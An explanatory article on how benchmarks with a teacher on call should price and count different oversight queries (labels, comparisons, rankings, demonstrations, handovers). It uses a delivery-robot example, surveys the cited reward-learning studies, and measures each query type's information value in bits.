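# Pricing different kinds of oversight query: reward labels, comparisons, demonstrations and handing over control

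## How a benchmark with a teacher on call works, and why its queries differ

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare AI systems. Most benchmarks have the system work alone, but some put a teacher on call, and the system may ask for help while it learns or works. Its score then depends on both how well it does and how much it asks. A thumbs up takes a person a few seconds, while showing how to do the whole task takes minutes. A person who takes over the controls also does some of the system's work. The benchmark's designer therefore has to set a price for each kind of request, meaning how heavily it counts against the system's score. Changing these prices may change how the systems rank.

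### The agent, the true reward and the teacher

The *agent* is the system being tested. It acts step by step in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated street, and one complete attempt at the task is an *episode*. The benchmark scores the agent's behaviour with a hidden function called the *true reward*, and the sum of true reward over an episode is the *return*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the agent sees its reward after every step, but with a teacher on call it usually doesn't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, described a setup in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes and can ask to see it where that would help most. Its score counts the reward from all episodes, so it gains nothing by asking about the easy ones and guessing on the hard ones.

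A *query* is one request from the agent to a teacher, together with the answer. The *teacher* is whoever answers, either a person or a program standing in for one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 43 planning tasks with a teacher on call. The agent receives a request for a plan and incomplete records, an operator (the teacher) holds the missing facts, and a judge scores the plan against the true conditions. For example, a dispatcher might ask for today's delivery routes and forget to mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. An agent that never asks about that driver may well assign a route that is too long. When facts were missing, the four language models in the study produced a first plan that nobody could carry out on 58 to 98% of tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

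People are slow and hard to schedule, so many experiments use an *oracle*, a simulated teacher that answers from the benchmark's true reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one alongside human teachers. When asked which of two short clips of behaviour was better, it immediately picked the one with the higher true reward. Oracles can also simulate other kinds of answer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, produced ratings from 1 to 10 by sorting returns into ten bands of equal width, and took demonstrations from agents that had already learned the task well. Because an oracle answers every kind of query without taking anyone's time, the simulation can't be used to measure what each query would cost with a human teacher, and the designer has to get those costs from another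 source.

### Why oversight is rationed

The most obvious reason is that a learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, and it is impractical for a person to score all of it. Their agents learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task, and part of the stated goal was to make as few queries as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, a user would spend a few hours inspecting the result before judging it, but no user will do that for every training run. The paper calls the oversight that is available a "limited oversight budget".

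Answering many queries can also wear out a person's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its users by default to approve each command before it ran, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of such prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If that is right, a query can make the answers to later queries worse, in addition to taking up the user's time.

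### Four kinds of query

A *reward label* is a number, or a thumbs up or down, that the teacher gives to one piece of behaviour. For example, a taxi passenger gives a reward label by rating a ride four stars out of five, without explaining what a five-star ride would have looked like.

In a *comparison*, the teacher chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people prefer. But a comparison doesn't show whether the chosen behaviour is good, since both options may be bad.

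A *demonstration* is a full example of the task done by the teacher, as when a parent slowly ties a shoelace while a child watches. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) note in *MAVRL* that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the path the expert took. A child who has only seen the knot tied well doesn't know what to do with a tangled one.

A *handover* (or deferral) gives control for one or more steps to a *mentor*, a teacher who can act in the environment in the agent's place. A learner driver who swaps seats with the instructor at a tight parking space has made a handover. In a *consultation*, the agent gets advice but keeps control, as when the learner asks which way to turn the wheel and goes on driving. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built around handovers. At every time step, the agent, called the "novice", decides whether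 to act or give an expert control of its body, and it can also take control back.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers an explanation for why some kinds of answer teach more than others. It treats every answer as a choice from a set of options. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration is a choice among everything the teacher could have done, so a single demonstration ranks one behaviour at or above all the alternatives. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. When the teacher chooses between two paths that both end at the goal, the choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration shows both the goal and the need to avoid the rug, so fewer reward functions fit it.

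A handover also differs in that the mentor's steps are part of the episode, so any reward they earn counts toward the agent's return. A label, comparison or demonstration can raise the return only by changing what the agent does afterwards.

### A delivery robot with eight possible rewards

A small invented example lets us count these differences. A robot delivers parcels to a customer in a block of flats, and the true reward depends on three things the robot does not know: whether the customer wants the parcel in person or in a locker, whether they want it on the street side or the courtyard side, and whether a late delivery loses a little reward or a lot. Each has two possibilities, so there are eight reward functions, all equally likely at the start. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two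 answers are equally likely. The robot therefore starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty.

The robot has four actions: deliver in person at the street door, deliver in person at the courtyard door, use the street locker, or use the courtyard locker. Each requires a route of ten steps. The robot can send any of the four kinds of query before it sets out or along the way.

| Query | What the teacher does | Human time |
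|---|---|---|
| Reward label | Gives one route a thumbs up or down | 10 s |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two routes | 20 s |
| Demonstration | Shows one full delivery on a practice run | 60 s |
| Ten-step handover | Takes over (30 s), then drives ten steps (6 s each) | 90 s |

These times are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Real times depend on the task. The contractors who compared one- to two-second clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds per answer.

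### Two scoring rules

One way to score an agent is to take its return and subtract the price of its queries. Write G for the return, n for the number of queries of each type and p for the price of one such query, with the letters L, C, D and H for labels, comparisons, demonstrations and handovers:

score = G − (p_L·n_L + p_C·n_C + p_D·n_D + p_H·n_H)

Several benchmarks allow only one type of query. For example, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) deducts a fixed amount from the agent's score for each reward the agent chooses to see. Danesh and colleagues deduct an amount for each step the expert takes, set as a fraction of the average reward the expert earns per step. If that fraction is 1, a novice that leaves the whole task to the expert scores about zero.

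*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) applies the same rule to multiple-choice questions. A model either answers alone or consults an expert, and the expected score from consulting is the expert's accuracy minus a fixed penalty for asking and a penalty for waiting. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the asking penalty is 0.1 and the waiting penalty is 0.2, consulting earns 0.5 points on average, so a model should consult whenever its own chance of being right is below 50%. When the waiting penalty is 1.5, a model should never ask, because even a correct expert answer leaves it with a score of −0.5 or lower, but the models still asked.

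Under this rule, how often an agent queries depends heavily on the fee. In an experiment on online prediction, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) retuned one algorithm for each of six fees. The algorithm queried in 96% of rounds at a fee of 0.17, 79.4% at 0.51, 9.7% at 0.85 and 0.1% at 8.52. A benchmark that sets the fee at 0.51 will therefore mostly test how well an agent uses advice, while the same benchmark at 0.85 will mostly test how well it manages without advice.

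The other way is to fix a *budget*, a limit on the total price of an agent's queries, and to rank agents by return alone:

highest G, subject to p_L·n_L + p_C·n_C + p_D·n_D + p_H·n_H ≤ B

*SynAct* (2026) uses a budget of this sort. It allows B decision points and spends them on the moments that appear most consequential. In the experiments, a strong language model plays the expert. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of reward a minute of human time is worth, as they would if query prices were subtracted from the return. Only the *price ratios* matter, meaning the price of one query type divided by the price of another. If every price and the budget double, each agent can make exactly the same queries as before. However, an agent that stops asking halfway through its budget gets no credit for the unspent half.

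### A plain count is a price list too

Counting queries, as many benchmarks seem to do, implicitly gives every query the same price. When every p in either formula is 1, the sum in brackets is the total number of queries.

Counting every query equally may do little harm in a benchmark with one type of query, because one question in words is at least roughly like another. The operator in Tang and colleagues' tasks may send at most 15 messages, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) computes a score called Ask-F1 in which each question counts equally. The score combines the share of the agent's questions that were relevant with the share of its obstacles that the questions cleared.

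Equal prices are harder to defend when a benchmark mixes query types. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) sets puzzles in which the agent must infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. A wrong attempt costs 1 and returns only the verdict "incorrect", which makes it a kind of reward label. A demonstration, which is one more worked pair of grids, also costs 1. The agent may use up to eight of each per puzzle, a failed puzzle costs the full 16, and the score is the share of that budget consumed. A puzzle therefore scores 25% whether the agent solves it after four wrong attempts or after four demonstrations. Programs generate the puzzles, so equal prices don't affect anyone's workload, but they would with a human teacher.

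In the delivery robot example, robots that make the same number of queries can take very different amounts of a person's time. Under a cap of five queries, one robot could use five labels and take 50 seconds, while another could use five ten-step handovers and take 450. Ranking robots by query count can also reverse their ranking by time. If two robots reach the same return, one after two demonstrations and the other after six labels, the first ranks higher by query count but takes 120 seconds of a person's time, compared with 60 for the second.

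The same problem arises when studies compare query types. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, gave every type a budget of five queries and found that demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most. That is a fair test of what one query yields, but at the robot's invented times, five demonstrations take as long as fifteen comparisons, and the test doesn't show which of those a teacher should prefer. Baur and colleagues say their budgets give every feedback type an identical number of samples, but the numbers they list for their grid worlds are 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration. The unequal allocation may be more sensible, since it treats a demonstration as much bigger than a comparison, but they don't say how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

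### What a price could track

If prices should not all be 1, three natural bases for setting them are the information in an answer (how much uncertainty about the reward it removes), the benefit to the agent (how much its return rises because it asked), and the time and effort a person needs to answer.

The information a query gives, the benefit it brings and the time it takes do not rise and fall together. An answer that settles how much the customer minds lateness removes one of the robot's 3 bits of uncertainty but brings no benefit, because all four routes take ten steps and the best action stays the same. Tang and colleagues deliberately include facts like this. In one of their tasks, the return time of one vehicle changes the best plan, while the return time of the other, worded in the same way, does not. A thumbs label and a comparison each have two possible answers, so each can give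 at most 1 bit, but the comparison takes twice as long. A demonstration of the right delivery and a handover of the whole route can both get today's parcel to the right place, but the demonstration takes 60 seconds and the handover takes 90.

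## Deciding what counts as one query

Before setting a price per query, a designer has to decide what counts as one query. Suppose the delivery robot asks its teacher to rank all four routes from best to worst. The answer to this single request settles six comparisons, one for each pair of routes. A designer who charges per request would count one query, but one who charges per comparison would count six and have to refuse the request under a cap of five queries.

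### Rankings and the comparisons inside them

A ranking of N items has N! possible answers (N × (N−1) × … × 1) and implies N(N−1)/2 comparisons. Three items give 6 possible answers and 3 comparisons, and four items give 24 and 6. But the comparisons overlap. If the teacher ranks A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three pairs follow. An agent that asked for well-chosen comparisons one at a time could sort four items with at most five comparisons.

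A ranking may also take much less time than the comparisons it replaces. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) cites a result by Liang and Grauman that putting four images in order costs about the same as ordering two. If that held for the robot's routes, ranking four would take about 20 seconds, and a designer who counted the ranking as six comparisons would charge for 120 seconds. The result may not hold for routes, because a person can take in four pictures at a glance but has to follow four routes one by one.

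Some studies ask only for the best item. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers pick the best of four texts, so that they read the prompt once for every four options instead of every two. The study counted each choice as one comparison, although the winner beats three other texts. Its 5,000 "comparisons" would be 15,000 if it had counted each of those pairs. It also sent 5% of the questions to five people and included the repeats in its totals, so one question could count five times.

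The two counts can differ enormously. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed a person a map of about 2,000 moments from an agent's behaviour, with similar moments close together. The person circled groups of moments and ranked the groups, and the program treated every moment in a higher-ranked group as better than every moment in a lower-ranked one. With four groups of 50, for example, one ranking would produce 6 × 50 × 50 = 15,000 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of these would be nearly identical.

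Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods by human time. In one test, simulated people gave the answers used to train a simulated cheetah to stand on its head. Single comparisons, at an assumed 3 seconds each, took 12,489 seconds to reach their best result, and group rankings matched it in 1,800 seconds. Counting comparisons would not have shown this advantage, because the single-comparison method used only about 4,160, fewer than one ranking of four groups of 50 would produce.

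### Three comparisons after one reading

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that reading a passage would take 2.5 minutes and each comparison of two summaries would take 1.5 minutes. Three comparisons would therefore take 12 minutes on three different passages, but 7 minutes on the same passage, which would need to be read only once. In practice, comparisons on the same passage were faster still, at about 1.8 minutes each, or 5.4 minutes for three.

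The agent also learns less from the three answers than it would from three unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues usually had people compare every pair among three summaries. Three two-way choices have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, but two of these are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse). A consistent person can give only the other six, so the answers carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits instead of 3. These six patterns are the six possible rankings of three items. A benchmark that counts the comparisons as three queries and the ranking as one therefore counts the same judgment in two different ways.

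The same question comes up when a teacher judges several qualities at once. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, describe a platform on which a person can watch two clips of a robot and compare them separately on several attributes. If the attributes were speed, stride length and posture, one viewing would give three answers.

### A demonstration of T steps

A ten-step demonstration can count as one query, or as ten because the expert shows the right move at each step. Li and Zhang (2024) show in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that this choice can decide which learning method looks better. They compare two ways of learning from an expert. In behaviour cloning, the agent copies complete demonstrations that the expert recorded in advance. In interactive learning, the agent makes its own attempt, and the expert then says what they would have done in situations the agent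 reached.

Earlier theoretical work had found that when researchers count whole episodes, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang count single steps instead. Their method, STAGGER, asks the expert about just one step of each attempt, and they prove that it can beat behaviour cloning, provided the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes with little loss. They also tested it on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. When every answered step counted equally, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many answered steps.

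The proof also shows how much the result depends on price. Let C be the cost of one interactive answer divided by the cost of one recorded step. Let R be the highest possible return, and μ the most return that one wrong move can lose if the expert acts from then on. STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is much smaller than R/μ. If R is 100 and μ is 5, R/μ is 20, so STAGGER keeps its advantage when an interactive answer costs several times as much as a recorded step, but loses it at 20 times.

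Li and Zhang add that, in an episode of H steps, labelling one step should cost at least 1/H as much as labelling the whole episode at once. Otherwise, an agent could get the same labels more cheaply by asking about each step separately.

### A handover of k steps

A designer can count handovers by the number of times control changes hands or by the number of steps the mentor takes. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a human mentor takes control ten times for two steps each, or twice for ten steps each. Both come to 20 steps, but the first interrupts the mentor five times as often.

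In their experiment with real cloth, a robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, and could call on a person. An older method, SafeDAgger, took control back as soon as a classifier predicted that the robot would act much as the person would. LazyDAgger left the person in charge until the robot's proposed move closely matched what the person was actually doing. These are the totals over ten trials:

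| Method | Changes of control | Steps by the person | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 53 | 34 | 2 |
| LazyDAgger | 21 | 43 | 8 |

LazyDAgger asked for less help if we count changes of control, but more if we count steps. The benchmark by Danesh and colleagues charges by the step, so LazyDAgger would have cost more under its rule.

### A taxonomy of requests

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes such requests using four measures, without first deciding how many queries they are: how much behaviour the person sees (query size), how much the person gives back (response size), how many ways the person can choose where to step in, and how many different answers are possible. In the table, T is the number of steps in one piece of behaviour, N the number of pieces in a ranking, and m the number of moves available at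 each step.

| Query | Query size | Response size | Ways to choose where to intervene | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs label | T | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison | 2T | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranking | N × T | N | 0 | N! |
| Demonstration | 0 | T | 0 | mᵀ |
| Correction of i steps | T | i (from 0 to T) | 2ᵀ | mⁱ |

A zero in the fourth column means the person has to respond to the whole piece. In a correction, the person can change or leave each of the T steps, so there are 2ᵀ ways to choose where to intervene. The response size of a comparison is 2 because Koppol and colleagues treat it as a ranking of two items.

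The last column alone isn't enough to price a query, because a choice among more answers can tell the agent more without being harder for a person to make. Koppol and colleagues expected requests with more possible answers to be harder, and tested this with 144 participants who either landed a simulated spacecraft or captioned images. Demonstrations had by far the most possible answers, yet they were among the easiest to use. The researchers suggest this is probably because people take mental shortcuts. Someone steering a spacecraft, for example, doesn't consider every possible flight path.

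The number of possible answers can't serve as the price. If the delivery robot can make four different moves at each of its ten steps, a demonstration has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible answers and a comparison has two. Pricing by these counts would make the demonstration over 500,000 times as expensive as the comparison, although it takes only three times as long. Taking logarithms still gives a ratio of 20 to 1. The count also depends on how finely the designer describes the answer. If a demonstration only picks one of the robot's four delivery options, it has four possible answers.

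The taxonomy has no row for handovers. A k-step handover would look the same as a k-step demonstration, because none of the four measures shows whether the teacher acted in a practice run or in the real episode.

### One call on the teacher

A workable rule is to count each unbroken period of the teacher's attention as one query. The period starts when the teacher turns to the request and ends when they have given the last answer, or handed back control, and are free to do something else. By this rule, a ranking is one query, and so are three comparisons after one reading, a demonstration of any length, and a handover from when the mentor takes control until they give it back.

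The main reason for counting each call as one query is that some of the teacher's work happens once per call, however much the teacher then does. Wu and colleagues' readers had to read the passage, and Hoque and colleagues' supervisor had to stop other work and take the controls. A program can also log when a call starts and ends without analyzing its contents.

This rule settles what goes into one log entry, but not the entry's price. A flat price per call would reward agents for packing everything into one huge request. The log has to record what happened during the call because the price has to depend on it.

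### What to record for each query

The right-hand column shows an entry for one of the delivery robot's ten-step handovers.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Label, comparison, ranking, demonstration, handover and so on | Handover |
| Material shown | Everything the teacher saw before answering | Street map and camera view |
| Answer | Every separate judgment or move | The mentor's ten moves |
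| Steps of control | Steps the teacher took in the real episode | 10 |
| Start and end | When the teacher turned to the request and when they finished | 10:02:15 to 10:03:45 |
| Waiting time | From the agent's request to the start | 45 s |
| Who answered | A code for the person, or the name of the program | Mentor 2 |
| What else the agent saw | Anything the agent learned besides the answer | The customer came down to the street door |

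Existing tools store part of this. Yuan and colleagues save each comparison as the two clips and the answer, and allow "equal" as a third answer, which couldn't be recorded in a log of only wins and losses. The format in *RLHF-Blender* (2023) marks whether feedback is absolute or relative and whether it applies to a single state, a segment or an entire episode. It also gives the material a timestamp, but one timestamp can't show how long an answer took.

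Start and end times also need a stated rule. Zhang and colleagues timed from when the map appeared on the screen until the person submitted the ranking, so loading time didn't count. Recording loading time separately lets readers include or exclude it.

The material shown should include what the teacher had already read. Wu and colleagues' readers often worked through neighbouring passages in one sitting, which saved time because they already knew what came before. A newcomer would probably have taken longer to make the same comparison.

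Who answered a query matters because people disagree. On four-way choices, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

The last field matters most for handovers. In the example, the mentor's moves show the robot a route, but the customer coming to the street door also suggests where they like to collect parcels. If the log kept only the moves, a reader would underestimate what the robot learned.

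### Applying other prices later

Records like these let a reader who disagrees with the benchmark's prices replace them. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on a person as L × (changes of control) + (steps), where L is the time one change takes, measured in steps. For the cloth experiment this gives 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger. If the person sits at the controls and L is only 0.1, the burdens are 39.3 and 45.1, so SafeDAgger burdens the person less. If the person has to walk over from another job and L is 5, they are 299 and 148. The burdens are equal when L is about 0.28. Readers can work this out for their own workplace because the paper reports both counts rather than a single total at L = 5.

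Li and Zhang's results also depend on the price. When interactive answers and recorded steps cost the same, STAGGER did about as well as a mixed method that starts from some recorded demonstrations. When interactive answers cost twice as much, the mixed method did better on the four simulated robots, provided it used a suitable share of demonstrations.

Researchers can use a log to calculate what the recorded behaviour would have cost at other prices, but finding out how an agent would have behaved at those prices takes a new run. In the online prediction experiment described earlier, the algorithm asked far less often when the fee was higher. Applying the higher fee to the log from the low-fee run would therefore charge the algorithm for many queries it would not have made.

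## Measuring what an answer tells the agent, in bits

A query log records the teacher's answer but not how much the agent learned from it. Information theory can measure this in bits, given what the agent believed before it asked and a model of how the teacher arrives at an answer.

### Entropy and expected information gain

*Entropy* is the standard measure of uncertainty. If each possible reward r has probability P(r), the entropy is

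H(R) = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r)

The delivery robot starts with eight equally likely rewards, so its entropy is 3 bits. If it were 99% sure of one reward and the other seven shared the remaining 1%, the entropy would be about 0.11 bits.

An answer changes these probabilities, but the agent doesn't know in advance which answer it will get. *Expected information gain* therefore averages over the possible answers a:

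gain = H(R) − average of H(R | a)

Here H(R | a) is the entropy that remains after answer a. Calculating the gain this way means working out a new set of beliefs for every possible answer, and there is usually an easier way. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | a) / P(r) = P(a | r) / P(a)

The gain is the average of log₂ of the left-hand ratio, taken over all combinations of reward and answer. It must therefore equal the average of log₂ of the right-hand ratio, which works out as

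gain = H(A) − average of H(A | r)

H(A) is the agent's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. H(A | r) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the reward, because the teacher sometimes slips or has no preference. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to choose a robot's questions. If the reward fully determines the teacher's answer, H(A | r) is zero and the gain equals H(A).

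### The delivery robot's queries in bits

Suppose the robot shows its teacher an in-person delivery at the street door that arrives five minutes late. The teacher gives a thumbs up only if the customer wants the parcel in person, wants it on the street side and hardly minds lateness, which is true under one of the eight possible rewards. A thumbs up would identify the reward and give 3 bits. A thumbs down, which is seven times as likely, would rule out only one reward and give 0.19 bits, so the label gives 0.54 bits on average. If the same delivery arrived on time, two of the eight rewards would lead to a thumbs up, and the average would be 0.81 bits. The information gained therefore depends on both the type of query and the delivery the robot shows.

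A comparison between the street door and the street locker splits the rewards four against four, so it gives 1 bit. If the teacher picks the wrong option one time in ten, the two answers are still equally likely from the robot's point of view, but 0.47 bits of the uncertainty now come from the teacher's mistakes, so the gain falls to 0.53 bits. One wrong answer in ten removes almost half the information because the robot can't tell which answers are wrong.

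A demonstration shows one of four best routes, each right for two of the eight rewards. It gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits and leaves the robot unsure only about lateness.

Writing the same demonstration down, with four possible moves at each of ten steps, takes 20 bits. Most of those bits describe turns that the robot could work out from the street map if it knew the parcel should go to the courtyard locker. If the teacher chose at random among eight equally good routes to each destination, H(A) would rise from 2 to 5 bits, but the gain would still be 2 bits, because the other 3 would remain unpredictable even to a robot that knew the reward. A designer who priced demonstrations by their length in steps would mostly be charging for information about the route.

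| Query | Gain if the teacher never errs | Gain if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the late delivery | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Comparison, street door or street locker | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Demonstration | 2 bits | 1.37 bits |

The last figure assumes that a mistaken demonstration is equally likely to show any of the three wrong deliveries. Errors change the ratios between query types as well as the gains. A demonstration gives twice as much information as a comparison in the middle column and 2.6 times as much in the right-hand column.

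### How the answer depends on the reward

A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. Baur and colleagues use a more realistic model for each of four kinds of answer.

For comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of picking an option rises with its return:

P(teacher picks 1) = e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂))

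R₁ and R₂ are the two returns, and β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the error rate approaches zero. The error rate depends on β times the gap between the returns. When that product is 2.2, the teacher errs one time in ten. If the gap is half as large, the teacher errs one time in four, and a comparison that splits the rewards evenly gives only 0.19 bits.

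Ratings use ordered categories. The teacher forms a slightly unreliable impression of the return and reports the band it falls into:

P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

F is the S-shaped logistic curve, and the ψ's are the boundaries between bands, which need not be evenly spaced. A passenger who gives five stars to every ride without a mishap has a very wide top band, so a five-star rating from that passenger gives the agent little information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down label is a rating with two bands.

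For demonstrations, the model is a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who usually makes the best move and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(move m in situation s) = e^(βQ(s,m)) / Σ e^(βQ(s,m′))

Q(s,m) is the best return available after making move m, and the sum runs over all the moves m′ the teacher could have made. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole demonstration. A step that the teacher would take with the same probability under every reward, such as steering around a wall, gives the agent no information about the reward, so length alone doesn't make a demonstration more informative either.

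A stop signal, the press of a button that ends the robot's attempt, needs a *hazard model*, which gives the chance of an event at each moment if it hasn't happened yet:

P(stop at step t, if not before) = 1 − e^(−λDₜ)

Dₜ is the return that the robot has lost through poor moves so far, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ is the teacher's strictness. If λ is 0.5 and a mistake loses one point, the chance that the teacher stops the robot is 39%. A second such mistake immediately after raises it to as much as 63%. The robot also learns something when the teacher lets it carry on, because this means its moves were probably acceptable.

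### Learning from all four at once

Since every model links an answer to the same unknown reward, an agent can combine different kinds of answer by multiplying their probabilities:

P(r | all answers) ∝ P(r) × P(comparisons | r) × P(ratings | r) × P(demonstrations | r) × P(stops | r)

The answer models determine how many comparisons a demonstration counts for, so nobody has to set that number by hand. Exact calculation is practical for eight rewards but not for a realistic task. Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, trains a neural network to output a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each move's reward, and adjusts both until they fit all the answers.

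They tested it with simulated answers on three grid worlds and three control tasks. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random moves. With all four kinds of answer, the scores ranged from 93.5 to 100. No single kind scored as consistently. Demonstrations alone scored 95 on one grid but 46.5 on another, where comparisons alone scored 78.3. Using more kinds did not always help, though. On a spacecraft landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four kinds together scored 93.5.

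The combined agent also had much more data. On the grids it learned from 385 answers, while the agent that used only comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every agent on the grids got 64 answers in total:

| Grid world | All four kinds, 385 answers | All four kinds, 64 answers | Comparisons only, 64 answers | Demonstrations and ratings, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
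| Cliff | 100 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 99.1 |
| Sparse | 100 | 52.9 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| Trap | 95.3 | 46.3 | 74.5 | 55.5 |

Much of the advantage on the grids evidently came from more answers. Spreading 64 answers over four kinds did clearly worse than using comparisons alone on the trap grid. On the other two grids, the differences were within the margin of error. Combining demonstrations with ratings did very well on two grids, so mixing kinds can still help if the designer picks the right pair. On the control tasks, mixtures mostly did about as well as the best single kind. But this second test is also a plain count, in which a full demonstration and a single stop signal each count as one answer.

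### Why easy questions teach more

A question can tell an agent little even when the agent can't predict the answer. Volume removal, a well-known method, roughly works by choosing questions whose answers are hard to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it therefore rates showing the teacher the same behaviour twice as a perfect question, since both answers are equally likely. They also describe a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph divides the range in half, but no passenger could feel the difference.

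Information gain avoids this by subtracting the teacher's own unpredictability. Suppose the delivery robot asks its teacher to choose between the street door and the courtyard locker. Of the eight rewards, two favour the street door on both counts, two favour the courtyard locker on both, and four favour each option on one count. If the teacher flips a coin in those four cases, the answer is as unpredictable as before, but the gain is only 0.5 bits. Asking about the street door and the street locker, which differ in only one respect, gives 1 bit.

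Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer, and on the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Information gain thus partly reflects how hard a question is, but only where difficulty leads to mistakes. A question that someone answers correctly after two minutes of thought has the same gain as one they answer correctly at a glance.

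### What the agent already knows

The same question can give 1 bit early in a run and nothing later. Once a demonstration has shown that the customer wants to receive the parcel in person at the street door, comparing the street door with the street locker adds nothing. If the comparison comes first, it gives 1 bit and the demonstration adds 1 more. Both orders total 2 bits, and in general the order of a fixed set of queries doesn't change the expected total.

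Order matters when the agent chooses its questions as it goes. If the robot sees the demonstration first, it can then ask about the one thing it still doesn't know, which is whether the customer would rather have the parcel in person at the street door five minutes late or in the street locker on time. The answer gives 1 bit, for a total of 3. Before the demonstration, the same question would have given only 0.81 bits. A robot that always picks the question with the highest immediate gain would have asked about door or locker before the demonstration, which would then have answered that question again, for a total of only 2 bits.

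Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons gives, on average, at least as much information as the reverse. They assume a Boltzmann-rational teacher whose answers depend only on the reward and the current question, passive demonstrations (the agent has no influence over what they show), and an agent that picks each comparison for its immediate gain. The theorem follows directly for a single comparison, but the proof has a gap for a series, because picking the best next question doesn't always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this way of choosing comes without guarantees. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons on four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly.

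The theorem doesn't settle the order of queries in a benchmark where the agent can request a demonstration at any time. Bıyık and colleagues note that when the agent chooses among several kinds of query, the best order may depend on how informative and how costly each kind is. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose between demonstrations and comparisons in grid worlds, with a teacher who never made mistakes. Demonstrations were better at first, and comparisons became better once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward.

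Simulations also suggest how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. In Bıyık and colleagues' tests, an agent with one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as an agent with only comparisons that had 30 on a driving task, 35 on a landing task and 20 on a robot-arm task. The demonstration therefore replaced 20 comparisons in driving, 25 in landing and 10 with the robot arm, so no single exchange rate fits all three tasks. On the robot-arm task, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, which the researchers attributed to poor demonstrations because the task is hard to demonstrate.

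### When the answer model is wrong

All these figures depend on the answer model, and people may not answer as it predicts. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better than they expected. A customer who does this might give a clumsy delivery a thumbs up in the robot's first week and an equally clumsy one a thumbs down a month later. An agent that treated both labels as ratings of the delivery itself would wrongly conclude that the customer's wishes had changed.

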